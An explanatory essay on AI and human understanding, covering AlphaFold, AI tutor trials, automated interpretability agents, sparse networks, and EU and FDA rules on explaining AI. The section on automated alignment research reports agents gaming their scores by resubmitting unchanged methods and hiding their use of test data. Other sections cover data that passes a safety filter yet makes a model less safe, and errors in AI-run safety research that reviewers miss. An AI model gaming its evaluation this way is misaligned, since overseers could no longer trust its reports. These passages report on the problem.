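A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. For about 50 years, biologists tried to work out which shape a chain would take and how it folded into that shape. AlphaFold2 largely solved the first problem for single proteins, and two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold2 gives the finished shape, but not the order in which the parts of the chain fold or the forces that move them.

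AlphaFold2 gets much of its information by comparing a protein with its evolutionary relatives in other species. Suppose that position 10 has changed from a positive charge to a negative one in some relatives, and that position 57 has changed from negative to positive in nearly all of those relatives. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, where their opposite charges help hold it together. Many such pairs restrict the possible shapes, much as a list of distances between towns restricts the maps someone could draw.

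AlphaFold can find a protein's correct shape without simulating how the chain folds. It does less well with proteins that switch between two shapes. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues reported that several versions of AlphaFold together predicted both shapes for 35% of such proteins that had probably been in the training data, but for only one of seven that hadn't. They concluded that some of the successes came from memorizing training data.

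Other researchers have found signs that the network learned some physics. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold2 candidate shapes for proteins but withheld the evolutionary information, and it still distinguished good candidates from bad ones. The network may contain knowledge about folding that no biologist has. If so, studying its internals could teach people about proteins.

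### Illusions of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett describe three ways AI could make scientists believe they understand more than they do.

A scientist under the illusion of explanatory depth mistakes an AI tool's knowledge for her own. A biologist who can look up any protein's shape may feel that she understands how proteins fold. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported similar overconfidence about ordinary objects in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, then to write out an explanation. Most people lowered their ratings after trying.

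Scientists have an illusion of exploratory breadth when they think they are considering every hypothesis they could test, but are considering only those they can test with AI. For example, psychologists who replace human volunteers with language models can study how people answer a questionnaire, but not how they behave in a crowd.

The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, although its results reflect its training data and its developers' choices. In *Doing more but learning less* (2024), a university press release about the article, Crockett says that replacing people's diverse viewpoints with AI tools would undo progress towards including more perspectives in science.

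If most laboratories adopt the same tools, a few methods and questions could crowd out the rest, and an error in a popular tool could spread to many results. Messeri and Crockett fear a phase of science "in which we produce more but understand less".

Scientists have long relied on instruments they couldn't explain. Few biologists know how the lenses of an electron microscope work, but they can ask an engineer who does, whereas there may be nobody who can explain how a large neural network works. Still, Messeri and Crockett draw on research about people in general and did not measure whether scientists who use AI overestimate their understanding. Researchers could test this by repeating Rozenblit and Keil's experiment with two groups of biologists, one that uses AlphaFold and one that doesn't.

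### More papers on fewer topics

The best evidence on whether AI narrows science comes from publication records. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI in their research, counting older machine learning as well as chatbots. *Nature* published the paper's final version in 2026.

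Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. This suggests that they received about 1.6 times as many citations per paper (4.84 ÷ 3.02).

To measure breadth, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of this space than the others. Scientists who cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that the research following from these papers was less connected.

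The gains for individuals are hard to interpret because ambitious scientists in rich laboratories may be more likely both to use AI and to publish a lot. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI caused the differences. Their method also misses uses of AI that a paper doesn't mention.

A drop of less than 5% in breadth is modest, and it doesn't show that scientists are under an illusion. They may know what they are leaving out and choose topics with plenty of data because AI works best there. Hao and colleagues want AI that helps scientists make new observations as well as analyse existing data.

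*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) describes two opposing effects. AI makes it easier for scientists to search near what they already know, but may discourage them from looking further away. But if scientists put the time they save on routine work into unusual projects, science could become more creative overall. The paper therefore calls the net effect theoretically ambiguous.

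### Data leakage

Some scientific findings that depend on AI are wrong. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 fields that had found data leakage affecting 294 papers. Leakage occurs when a model gets information during training that it wouldn't have in real use, which makes its test score too high.

Suppose researchers have two X-rays from each of 100 patients, half of whom have a disease. They randomly put 100 images in the training set and the other 100 in the test set. Their model learns to match each patient's ribs to a diagnosis, but learns nothing about the disease. For about half of the test images, the same patient's other X-ray is in the training set, so the model gets them right. It guesses on the rest and gets half of those right. It therefore scores about 75% on the test, but would score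 50% on new patients, no better than chance. The researchers could have avoided the error by putting both of each patient's images in the same set.

Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined political science studies in which complex models had seemed to predict civil wars much more accurately than logistic regression. They found errors in the studies. In some cases, researchers had filled gaps in their data using the whole dataset, including the part they later used for testing. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage largely disappeared.

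Anyone with the data and code can find such errors without knowing how the model works internally. Opacity still contributes, because when nobody can tell what a model has learned, readers can judge it by little except its score.

### What scientists have learned from their models

In a few cases, researchers have studied an opaque model and gained knowledge that does not depend on it. The clearest case involves knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops in space. They describe a knot by numbers that stay the same however the loop bends. Some of these numbers come from geometry and others, such as the signature, from a different branch of mathematics.

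Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, working with mathematicians, trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometry (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, 2021). The network did far better than chance, so the signature and the geometry had to be related. The researchers then changed each geometric input slightly, measured how much the prediction changed, and found that three inputs mattered most.

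The mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby combined these three into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed that the signature was roughly half of it. Their first version of the rule had exceptions, but they proved a corrected one. Other mathematicians can read the proof without running the network.

To find new antibiotics, Felix Wong and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict which of about 12 million compounds would kill a common bacterium without harming human cells. For the most promising molecules, they then looked for the smallest part that the networks still scored highly. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found a new structural class of antibiotic that worked against drug-resistant infections in mice. Knowing which part of the molecule mattered gave them a starting point for designing related drugs.

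Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) used chess to test whether people can learn what an AI system has learned. They searched the activations of AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, for ideas that were rare in human games. They then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, along with the program's moves. All four did better afterward on new positions of the same kind. The study was small and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

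A partial explanation of a network was enough to give these researchers an idea they could check with a proof, a laboratory experiment or a game. But these are well-known successes, and nobody has counted how often scientists looked inside a model and learned nothing.

### Correct proofs that authors may not understand

In mathematics, more than in any other field, people can verify a result without understanding it. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof written in its language only if every step follows from the rules. It can therefore check an AI model's proof even if no one knows how the model produced it. Unlike the chemotherapy dose in Durán and Jongsma's argument for computational reliabilism, the proof doesn't need support from the model's past record.

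People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they intended. In Lean, for instance, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. So 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3, and the rule that *a* − *b* + *b* equals *a* doesn't always hold for natural numbers. A mathematician who forgot this could receive a valid proof of a different theorem from the one they meant to prove.

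Even a correct proof of the right theorem may disappoint mathematicians. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argued that their job is to advance human understanding of mathematics. He gave the example of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked a very large number of cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because mathematicians wanted to know why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

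STOC, a leading annual conference on theoretical computer science, has since faced this problem in practice. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". Such authors might be unable to answer basic questions about their own results at the conference.

For 2027, STOC's organisers therefore require each paper to have a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare slides with AI, but a listed author must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Each author may submit at most five papers, and STOC's *Call for Papers* makes human authors responsible for everything they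 submit.

The organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions if growth continued, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's public list shows 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last about 690 hours, or 7 hours for each of the 99 committee members if one person watched each video. That seems manageable, but an author could rehearse an explanation that AI had written. Live questions would be a better test but would take much more of the committee's time.

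The rise in submissions shows that people are writing more papers, but not how many authors fail to understand theirs, since a researcher who understands a problem well can also write faster with AI. The committee could get the first rough count by recording how many authors gave an inadequate explanation in the videos.

### Trials of AI tutors

Education researchers can measure understanding more directly by having students take tests without AI. They usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student in the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

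Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of that size in Sierra Leone. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Researchers randomly chose half the classes in each school and year group to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers introduced the topic, students worked in pairs with the AI, and the class then discussed what they had learned. An outside company wrote and ran the tests.

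Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of trials in economics, the final data included 1,637 students, and dropout didn't differ between the groups.

Students who were already good at mathematics benefited more. The gain rose by about 0.2 standard deviations (SD) for each SD increase in starting score, so a student who started 1 SD above average gained an estimated 0.45 SD, and a student who started 1 SD below gained about 0.06 SD. The Gemini classes also had tablets or computers and worked in pairs, while the other classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from the new kind of lesson.

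Students in a Tennessee study seldom used the AI tutor they were given. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools over two school years. They randomly assigned some year groups' weaker students to practise mathematics on the Khan Academy website with Khanmigo, a chatbot that gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The other year groups continued with their usual extra lessons, some of which used software without AI.

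The program raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Earlier studies imply similar gains from practising on Khan Academy without its chatbot, Khanmigo. Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo, the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were short answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

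In the third trial, students with access to an AI assistant did worse. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. According to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, they randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add the assistant to their courses. Among groups taking the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant. Participation in online course activities was 0.90 SD lower. Across all the courses, the difference in grades was 0.29 SD and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

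Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant. If those students accounted for the entire 0.37 SD fall in grades, their grades would have had to drop by about 2.5 SD (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. That is hard to believe, particularly since about 40% of those students used the assistant only once.

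The assistant may have changed how instructors taught, or the 15 instructors who received it may have differed by chance from the other 15, for instance by marking more strictly. It also rarely acted as a tutor, because it gave direct answers by default and only two instructors had it in tutor mode at the end of term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. The university is holding off on wider release, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026).

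A larger trial found the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (November 2026), Li, Bray and colleagues asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly assigned courses to use them immediately or a term later. The tools included coaches that asked questions, exam practice and simulated business meetings. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 SD (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

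The researchers had not planned in advance to exclude courses whose exams students could have taken with AI, but excluding them makes the scores a better measure of what students knew. Li and colleagues credit the result to giving instructors control. Maryland's instructors also had some control, since they could choose the course materials and the mode, but they started from a finished product and few changed its settings.

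| Trial | How students used AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | +0.26 SD in mathematics |
| Tennessee | As optional help during practice, and seldom | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in mathematics |
| Maryland | As an optional assistant, which 15% ever used | −0.37 SD in grades within the same course |
| 19 universities | Through tools their instructors designed | +0.32 SD on supervised exams |

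### Answers or hints

An experiment in a Turkish high school tested how the design of an AI tutor affects learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues divided nearly 1,000 students into three groups for four sessions of mathematics practice. One group had only textbooks and notes, and another had GPT-4 in a form much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a version of GPT-4 that was given teachers' notes on the solutions and common mistakes and instructed to give hints instead of answers.

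During practice, students with the ordinary version of the AI scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor version scored 127% higher. When all the students later took an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, while those who had used the tutor version scored about the same as the group without AI. Many students with the ordinary version had just asked it for the answer.

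Students with the ordinary version did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor version overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Messeri and Crockett describe this kind of illusion in scientists.

Later experiments suggest that a tutor need not always hold back answers. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor they could use only after reading on their own, or with unrestricted access to the tutor. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read first.

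In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. Those with an ordinary chatbot scored 0.27 SD higher on a test taken without AI, and the gain remained a week later. One possible reason for the difference from the Turkish result is that these students used AI to read about something new, whereas the Turkish students could use it to avoid doing their practice exercises.

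How students' practice is structured may matter more than whether their use of AI is restricted. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) studied online mathematics practice in which students had to get three answers in a row right. That requirement alone didn't improve scores on a later test. Combining it with AI help produced the most promising results, but they were only marginally significant.

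Teachers can also hand over too much of their work to AI. FutureEd describes a trial in which students felt less motivated when their teachers had an AI assistant. Students of initially weaker teachers also scored lower on final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suggested that teachers might be using AI "as a crutch".

### Ignorance of the tool and of the subject

None of these trials' results depended on what anyone knew about a model's internals. Both AI groups in Turkey used GPT-4, which was equally opaque in each, but only one group did worse in the exam. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro partway through the Sierra Leone trial, and teachers kept using Gemini. In the trial at 19 universities, one instructor tested an AI tool and kept it from students because its answers weren't accurate enough.

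Understanding how an AI model works is different from understanding the subject it is used for, such as algebra or protein folding. A student can understand the tool and still fail to learn the subject. Engineers understand pocket calculators completely, but a child who uses one for every sum won't learn to add. But students in Sierra Leone learned more mathematics with a model that nobody could fully explain.

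In science, people sometimes don't understand a subject partly because they don't understand the AI tool they use to study it. If AlphaFold has learned something about protein folding that no biologist knows, interpretability research could help biologists learn it. Such research couldn't help a student with algebra in the same way, because teachers already understand algebra.

There is stronger evidence of growing ignorance about how AI works than about the subjects people use it for, because the most capable models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. No study has measured whether scientists or students as a whole understand their subjects less than they did before chatbots. In trials, AI has both raised and lowered students' unaided scores.

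At a university in Texas, the share of A grades in courses with a lot of writing and coding rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT appeared, according to an analysis of more than 500,000 grades reported by The Decoder. The rise came mainly from homework, which students do unsupervised. Students may have learned more, but the pattern is more consistent with AI doing part of the work. Universities could check by comparing homework marks with supervised exam results in the same courses. If homework marks kept rising while students did worse in similar exams each year, students would know less about the subject.

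## Proposals for narrowing the gap

Nobody has a reliable test of how well people understand a large AI model, so it is hard to tell whether any attempt to narrow the gap is working. Some proposals aim to increase understanding, through faster research or models that are easier to interpret. Others would require explanations by law, test AI systems more thoroughly so that explanations matter less, or slow the development of stronger models while researchers catch up.

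### AI agents that study AI

An interpretability researcher has to guess at a mechanism, design an experiment, write the code and decide whether the result supports the guess. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, hand most of this work to AI agents. A person chooses the topic, and four agents then take turns:

1. **Hypothesis.** An agent searches a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and another of 43 million papers from 26 fields, then proposes an explanation to test.
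2. **Experiment.** A second agent chooses the data, the model and some of 32 standard methods. It runs a quick check before the full experiment.
3. **Verification.** A third agent checks that the reported numbers come from experiments that really ran, and that the conclusion holds with other methods, data or models.
4. **Iteration.** If the conclusion doesn't hold, a fourth agent sends the work back to the first or second, with comments from a different AI model.

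In one study, the system examined why language models confuse facts with people's beliefs. If a user says that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final really is. In Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights, the agents found an attention head that helps the model report what someone believes. Switching it off cut accuracy on questions about beliefs from 86% to 34%, but accuracy on questions about facts only from 78% to 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on facts to 21% but raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%, whereas general damage to the model would probably have lowered both scores.

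Another study found that a model can become less safe when trained on answers that a filter judged safe. The agents trained a model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the answers that passed the filter, and trained a second copy of the original model on them. This copy gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of laboratory safety questions, compared with 18.3% for a copy trained on safe answers from a normal model. A company that checked only the content of its training data could miss this risk.

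Wang and colleagues measured Mechanist's reliability by giving it the main claims of 16 recent papers, without the papers themselves, and asking it to test them. Three human experts gave its work average scores of 83% to 92% on four aspects, such as experimental design. Claude Code, a general programming agent, scored about 9 to 13 percentage points lower. However, Mechanist scored only 67% on safety topics. All the claims came from research papers, so the test gives little information about how often Mechanist would find support for a false claim. Wang and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and the standards of evidence, although Mechanist can run on its own.

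Automated research appeals most to people who want AI to be understood before it is adopted, because it could shorten the wait. But studying one behaviour in a model with a billion weights is still far from explaining how a commercial model writes a discharge letter.

### Repairs without explanations

Other agents try to fix a model's faults without explaining them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small open models, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, trained the model with each one for about half an hour and sent the result to a separate program for scoring.

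The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five tests. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the distance to a perfect result on three tests, it scores the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 43%. A method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest one. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

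The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour each, five agents would cost roughly $130 for that time, excluding the cost of training the models. One researcher working eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

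The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and others hid their use of test data.

Research on training models to invent fewer facts doesn't narrow the interpretability gap. A hospital could still benefit from such a model even if nobody knew why the training worked, so people who think tested performance is enough should welcome the research.

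### Deciding what to study

Agents do much worse when they have no score to improve. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals for which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while another researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Almost all the models did about as well as chance. In November 2026, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reported that newer models did no better.

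Experts' preferences are an imperfect standard. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed on only 53% of comparisons, and some had misread a proposal. A model that disagreed with them could sometimes be right. But *SoundnessBench*, which compares 12 models' ratings of 1,099 machine learning proposals with the opinions of expert reviewers, found a similar weakness. The models often rated poor proposals as sound, and when told to be harsher, they began to reject good ones instead.

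Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the novelty, impact and testability of Mechanist's hypotheses, and it rated them above those of two rival systems. The same model scored near chance on TASTE. The tasks differ, but that score makes the grades weak evidence that the hypotheses are worth testing.

AI is much better at planning experiments when the results are easy to measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. A separate agent wrote all the code, so the test measured the choice of experiments rather than programming skill. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one-thirtieth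 of the experts' average cost.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that give quick, clear feedback. Much of the work on making models more capable also gives such feedback, but interpretability has no single score for understanding. The same agents could therefore speed up the development of new models more than research into how models work, widening the gap the agents are meant to close. A developer could check this by comparing how many expert-hours its agents save on each kind of research.

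### Explanations nobody can check

Even if AI agents produce thousands of explanations, people may not be able to tell which are right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that AI-run safety research could mislead people even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Some tasks, such as deciding what a test of a weak model implies about a stronger one, have no clear standard of success, and people are bad at judging the results. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make mistakes that reviewers don't notice, because training has removed the ones they do notice.

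Agents also tend to share mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if they all rely on the same false assumption. In Mechanist's case studies, the four main agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so the agent that checked an experiment may have missed the same errors as the one that designed it.

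Bowkis and colleagues accept that people make mistakes too. Later experiments expose the errors in most sciences, but in safety research people might discover an error only after they have released a dangerous model. Barez and colleagues warn that automated interpretability, which can label millions of features, can also pass on errors and encourage automation bias. If an agent mislabels one feature, every explanation that includes it may be wrong.

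Durán and Jongsma's objection to post-hoc explanations applies here, because anyone who trusts an agent's account of a model has to trust the agent as well. Asking the agent for predictions can reduce the problem. If an agent reports that three neurons cause a model to ignore a patient's allergy, it should also predict what the model will write when those neurons are switched off. A person can check the prediction without following the agent's reasoning.

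Researchers could also test AI agents that explain what networks have learned by mixing in cases with known answers, such as models with planted faults and networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If the agents confidently explained what 30 of 100 random networks had learned, users would know to distrust them. These checks take computing time and human attention, which reduces the savings from automation.

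### Networks with few connections

Developers could instead build networks that are easier to understand. In an ordinary language model, thousands of numbers feed into each neuron, and most of them have some influence on it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on computer code, keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained.

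They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could still do a simple task. In the programming language Python, for example, text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same is true of double marks. One model did this in four steps:

1. It recorded single and double marks in separate numbers.
2. Two neurons turned these into one signal for "there is a quotation mark here" and another for which type it was.
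3. An attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the text.
4. The model wrote the matching mark.

The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything except these few connections, but it failed when they removed only these connections. Across a range of simple tasks, such circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

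Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips are designed to process large blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. At a fixed size, removing more weights also makes a model less capable. A larger model can regain some of the lost ability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Gao told MIT Technology Review that a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, might be possible within a few years.

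A later method needs less computation but simplifies less of the model. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2025), Florent Draye and colleagues took ordinary trained models with up to a billion weights and removed all but about 0.3% of the connections through which attention carries information between words. The models still predicted text about as well as before, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections. The neurons remained densely connected, so researchers could more easily see where information went than what the model did with it.

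Sparse networks extend Rudin's preference for readable models to language, but her rule against black boxes wouldn't yet require anyone to use sparse networks, because they perform worse than ordinary models for the same money. They might suit a narrow job that a small model can do, such as sorting patients' messages by urgency. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in ordinary models already have a recognisable meaning, developers may be able to get much of the same readability without the weaker performance or extra cost.

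### The European right to an explanation

The European Union gives people some rights to an explanation, whether or not researchers can provide a good one. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them.

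The EU's Court of Justice clarified people's right to an explanation of automated decisions in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment indicated she might not pay. The court ruled that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

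The credit agency had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making such a claim must show the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who then weighs secrecy against the person's right to know. Eric Loomis had no access to such a procedure in Wisconsin.

The GDPR's main weakness is that its rule on automated decisions applies only when a computer makes the decision alone. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole by holding that a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But the rule may not apply when a judge or teacher really weighs an AI's suggestion before deciding.

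Article 13 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where relevant, any features that help to explain its output. Article 86 lets a person affected by a serious decision based on certain high-risk systems ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when a person makes the final choice.

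The high-risk uses include marking students' work, deciding who gets into a university, assessing who is likely to reoffend and helping judges to apply the law. Article 86 covers only part of medicine. It applies to software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, but generally not to a diagnostic program that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research.

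The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The timing for Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different chapter, which applies from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rules that define high-risk systems, so people may be unable to rely on it until December 2027.

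### Whether a language model can comply

Suppose a university uses a language model to reject applicants, and one of them asks why. The university can describe the model's role and list the documents it gave the model. It can also remove one fact, such as a year out of education, and run the application again. If the model rejects the original in 18 of 20 runs and the altered version in 6 of 20, the year out clearly affects the result. Telling the applicant this would be close to the kind of answer the Court of Justice said might be enough.

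Such tests can't cover every combination of facts, and deleting a sentence may change the tone of an application as well as its content. The university still wouldn't know whether the model had treated the missing year as a sign of laziness, illness or poverty. Babic and Cohen's objection also applies, because an applicant who explained the year next time might be rejected for another reason.

The university can't safely fill the gap with the model's own account, which may leave out what influenced the answer. An engineer can't read the full reason from the network either. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain, and the unexplained part could include the factor that decided this application.

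Current methods can therefore probably meet a duty to describe the AI's role and show which changes would have altered the result. If courts also require an account of the principles a large language model actually applied, and take that to mean its internal computation, current methods can't reliably provide one. Courts haven't settled how strictly to interpret that requirement for language models.

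A university could avoid the problem by using the model only to extract each applicant's grades and experience, then ranking applicants with a published formula. Staff could check the extracted facts against the application, and anyone could follow the formula. The university would lose whatever the model might have noticed in a personal essay, but it could explain its rankings accurately. The duty to explain would then work mainly by changing what organisations build, as people who want understanding to come before adoption would hope.

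### The FDA's test of competence

American regulators are considering an approach that depends less on explanation. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. Ordinary software testing relies on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but the agency says that for generative AI, the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

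The agency's alternative borrows from the way medicine trains and licenses doctors. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes three parts:

- **Benchmarking.** The maker uses standard tests to measure the device's medical knowledge, analysis and safety, and how well it copes with new cases.
- **Clinical confirmation.** The maker checks the device in more realistic conditions. It might use past patients' data, actors playing patients, or a "shadow" trial in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it.
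- **Monitoring after sale.** The maker might repeat the benchmarks, have doctors review a sample of results and watch for declining performance.

The amount of evidence needed for a device would depend on how much it does by itself, from giving information to acting without supervision, and on how badly an error could hurt someone. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), functions that patients use directly may need tighter controls because patients are less likely than doctors to recognise a mistake.

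Under one proposal, a medical device maker would have to test its finished product, even if the product was built on another company's language model. The model's developer could give the FDA a confidential file about the model, which device makers could refer to with permission. But the developer could choose not to submit a file, and the file couldn't explain how the model works if the developer doesn't know.

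This is close to London's view that medicine should judge AI by trials, as it judges drugs. But the comparison with a doctor's licence assumes that good performance on a limited exam predicts good performance elsewhere. Medical schools have long experience of how human students fail, but the British study of chatbots found that a language model can do well on exam questions and still give people inconsistent advice.

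The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Patients would get useful devices sooner, but the first users would bear more of the risk. Checking only a sample of conversations can also miss rare dangers. If a device makes 10 life-threatening errors in 100,000 conversations and doctors review a random 1% of those conversations, the chance that they see any of the errors is about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Patient reports and automatic alarms for extreme doses would have to catch most of the rest.

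Lenz points out that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't explain how makers should define acceptable performance for a device whose answers vary, and thinks this question should come before the choice of tests. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also hasn't said how much evidence each level of risk would require.

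The FDA has not yet turned any of this into a rule or even a draft. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the agency hasn't said whether it already has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses. Its last major effort of this kind took about six years, from a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices to final guidance in August 2025 on planning later changes to them, according to the Congressional Research Service. At the same pace, guidance on generative AI would arrive in 2032. The FDA may set policy sooner through individual approvals, as Covington says it did for planned changes to AI devices.

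### Slowing the strongest models

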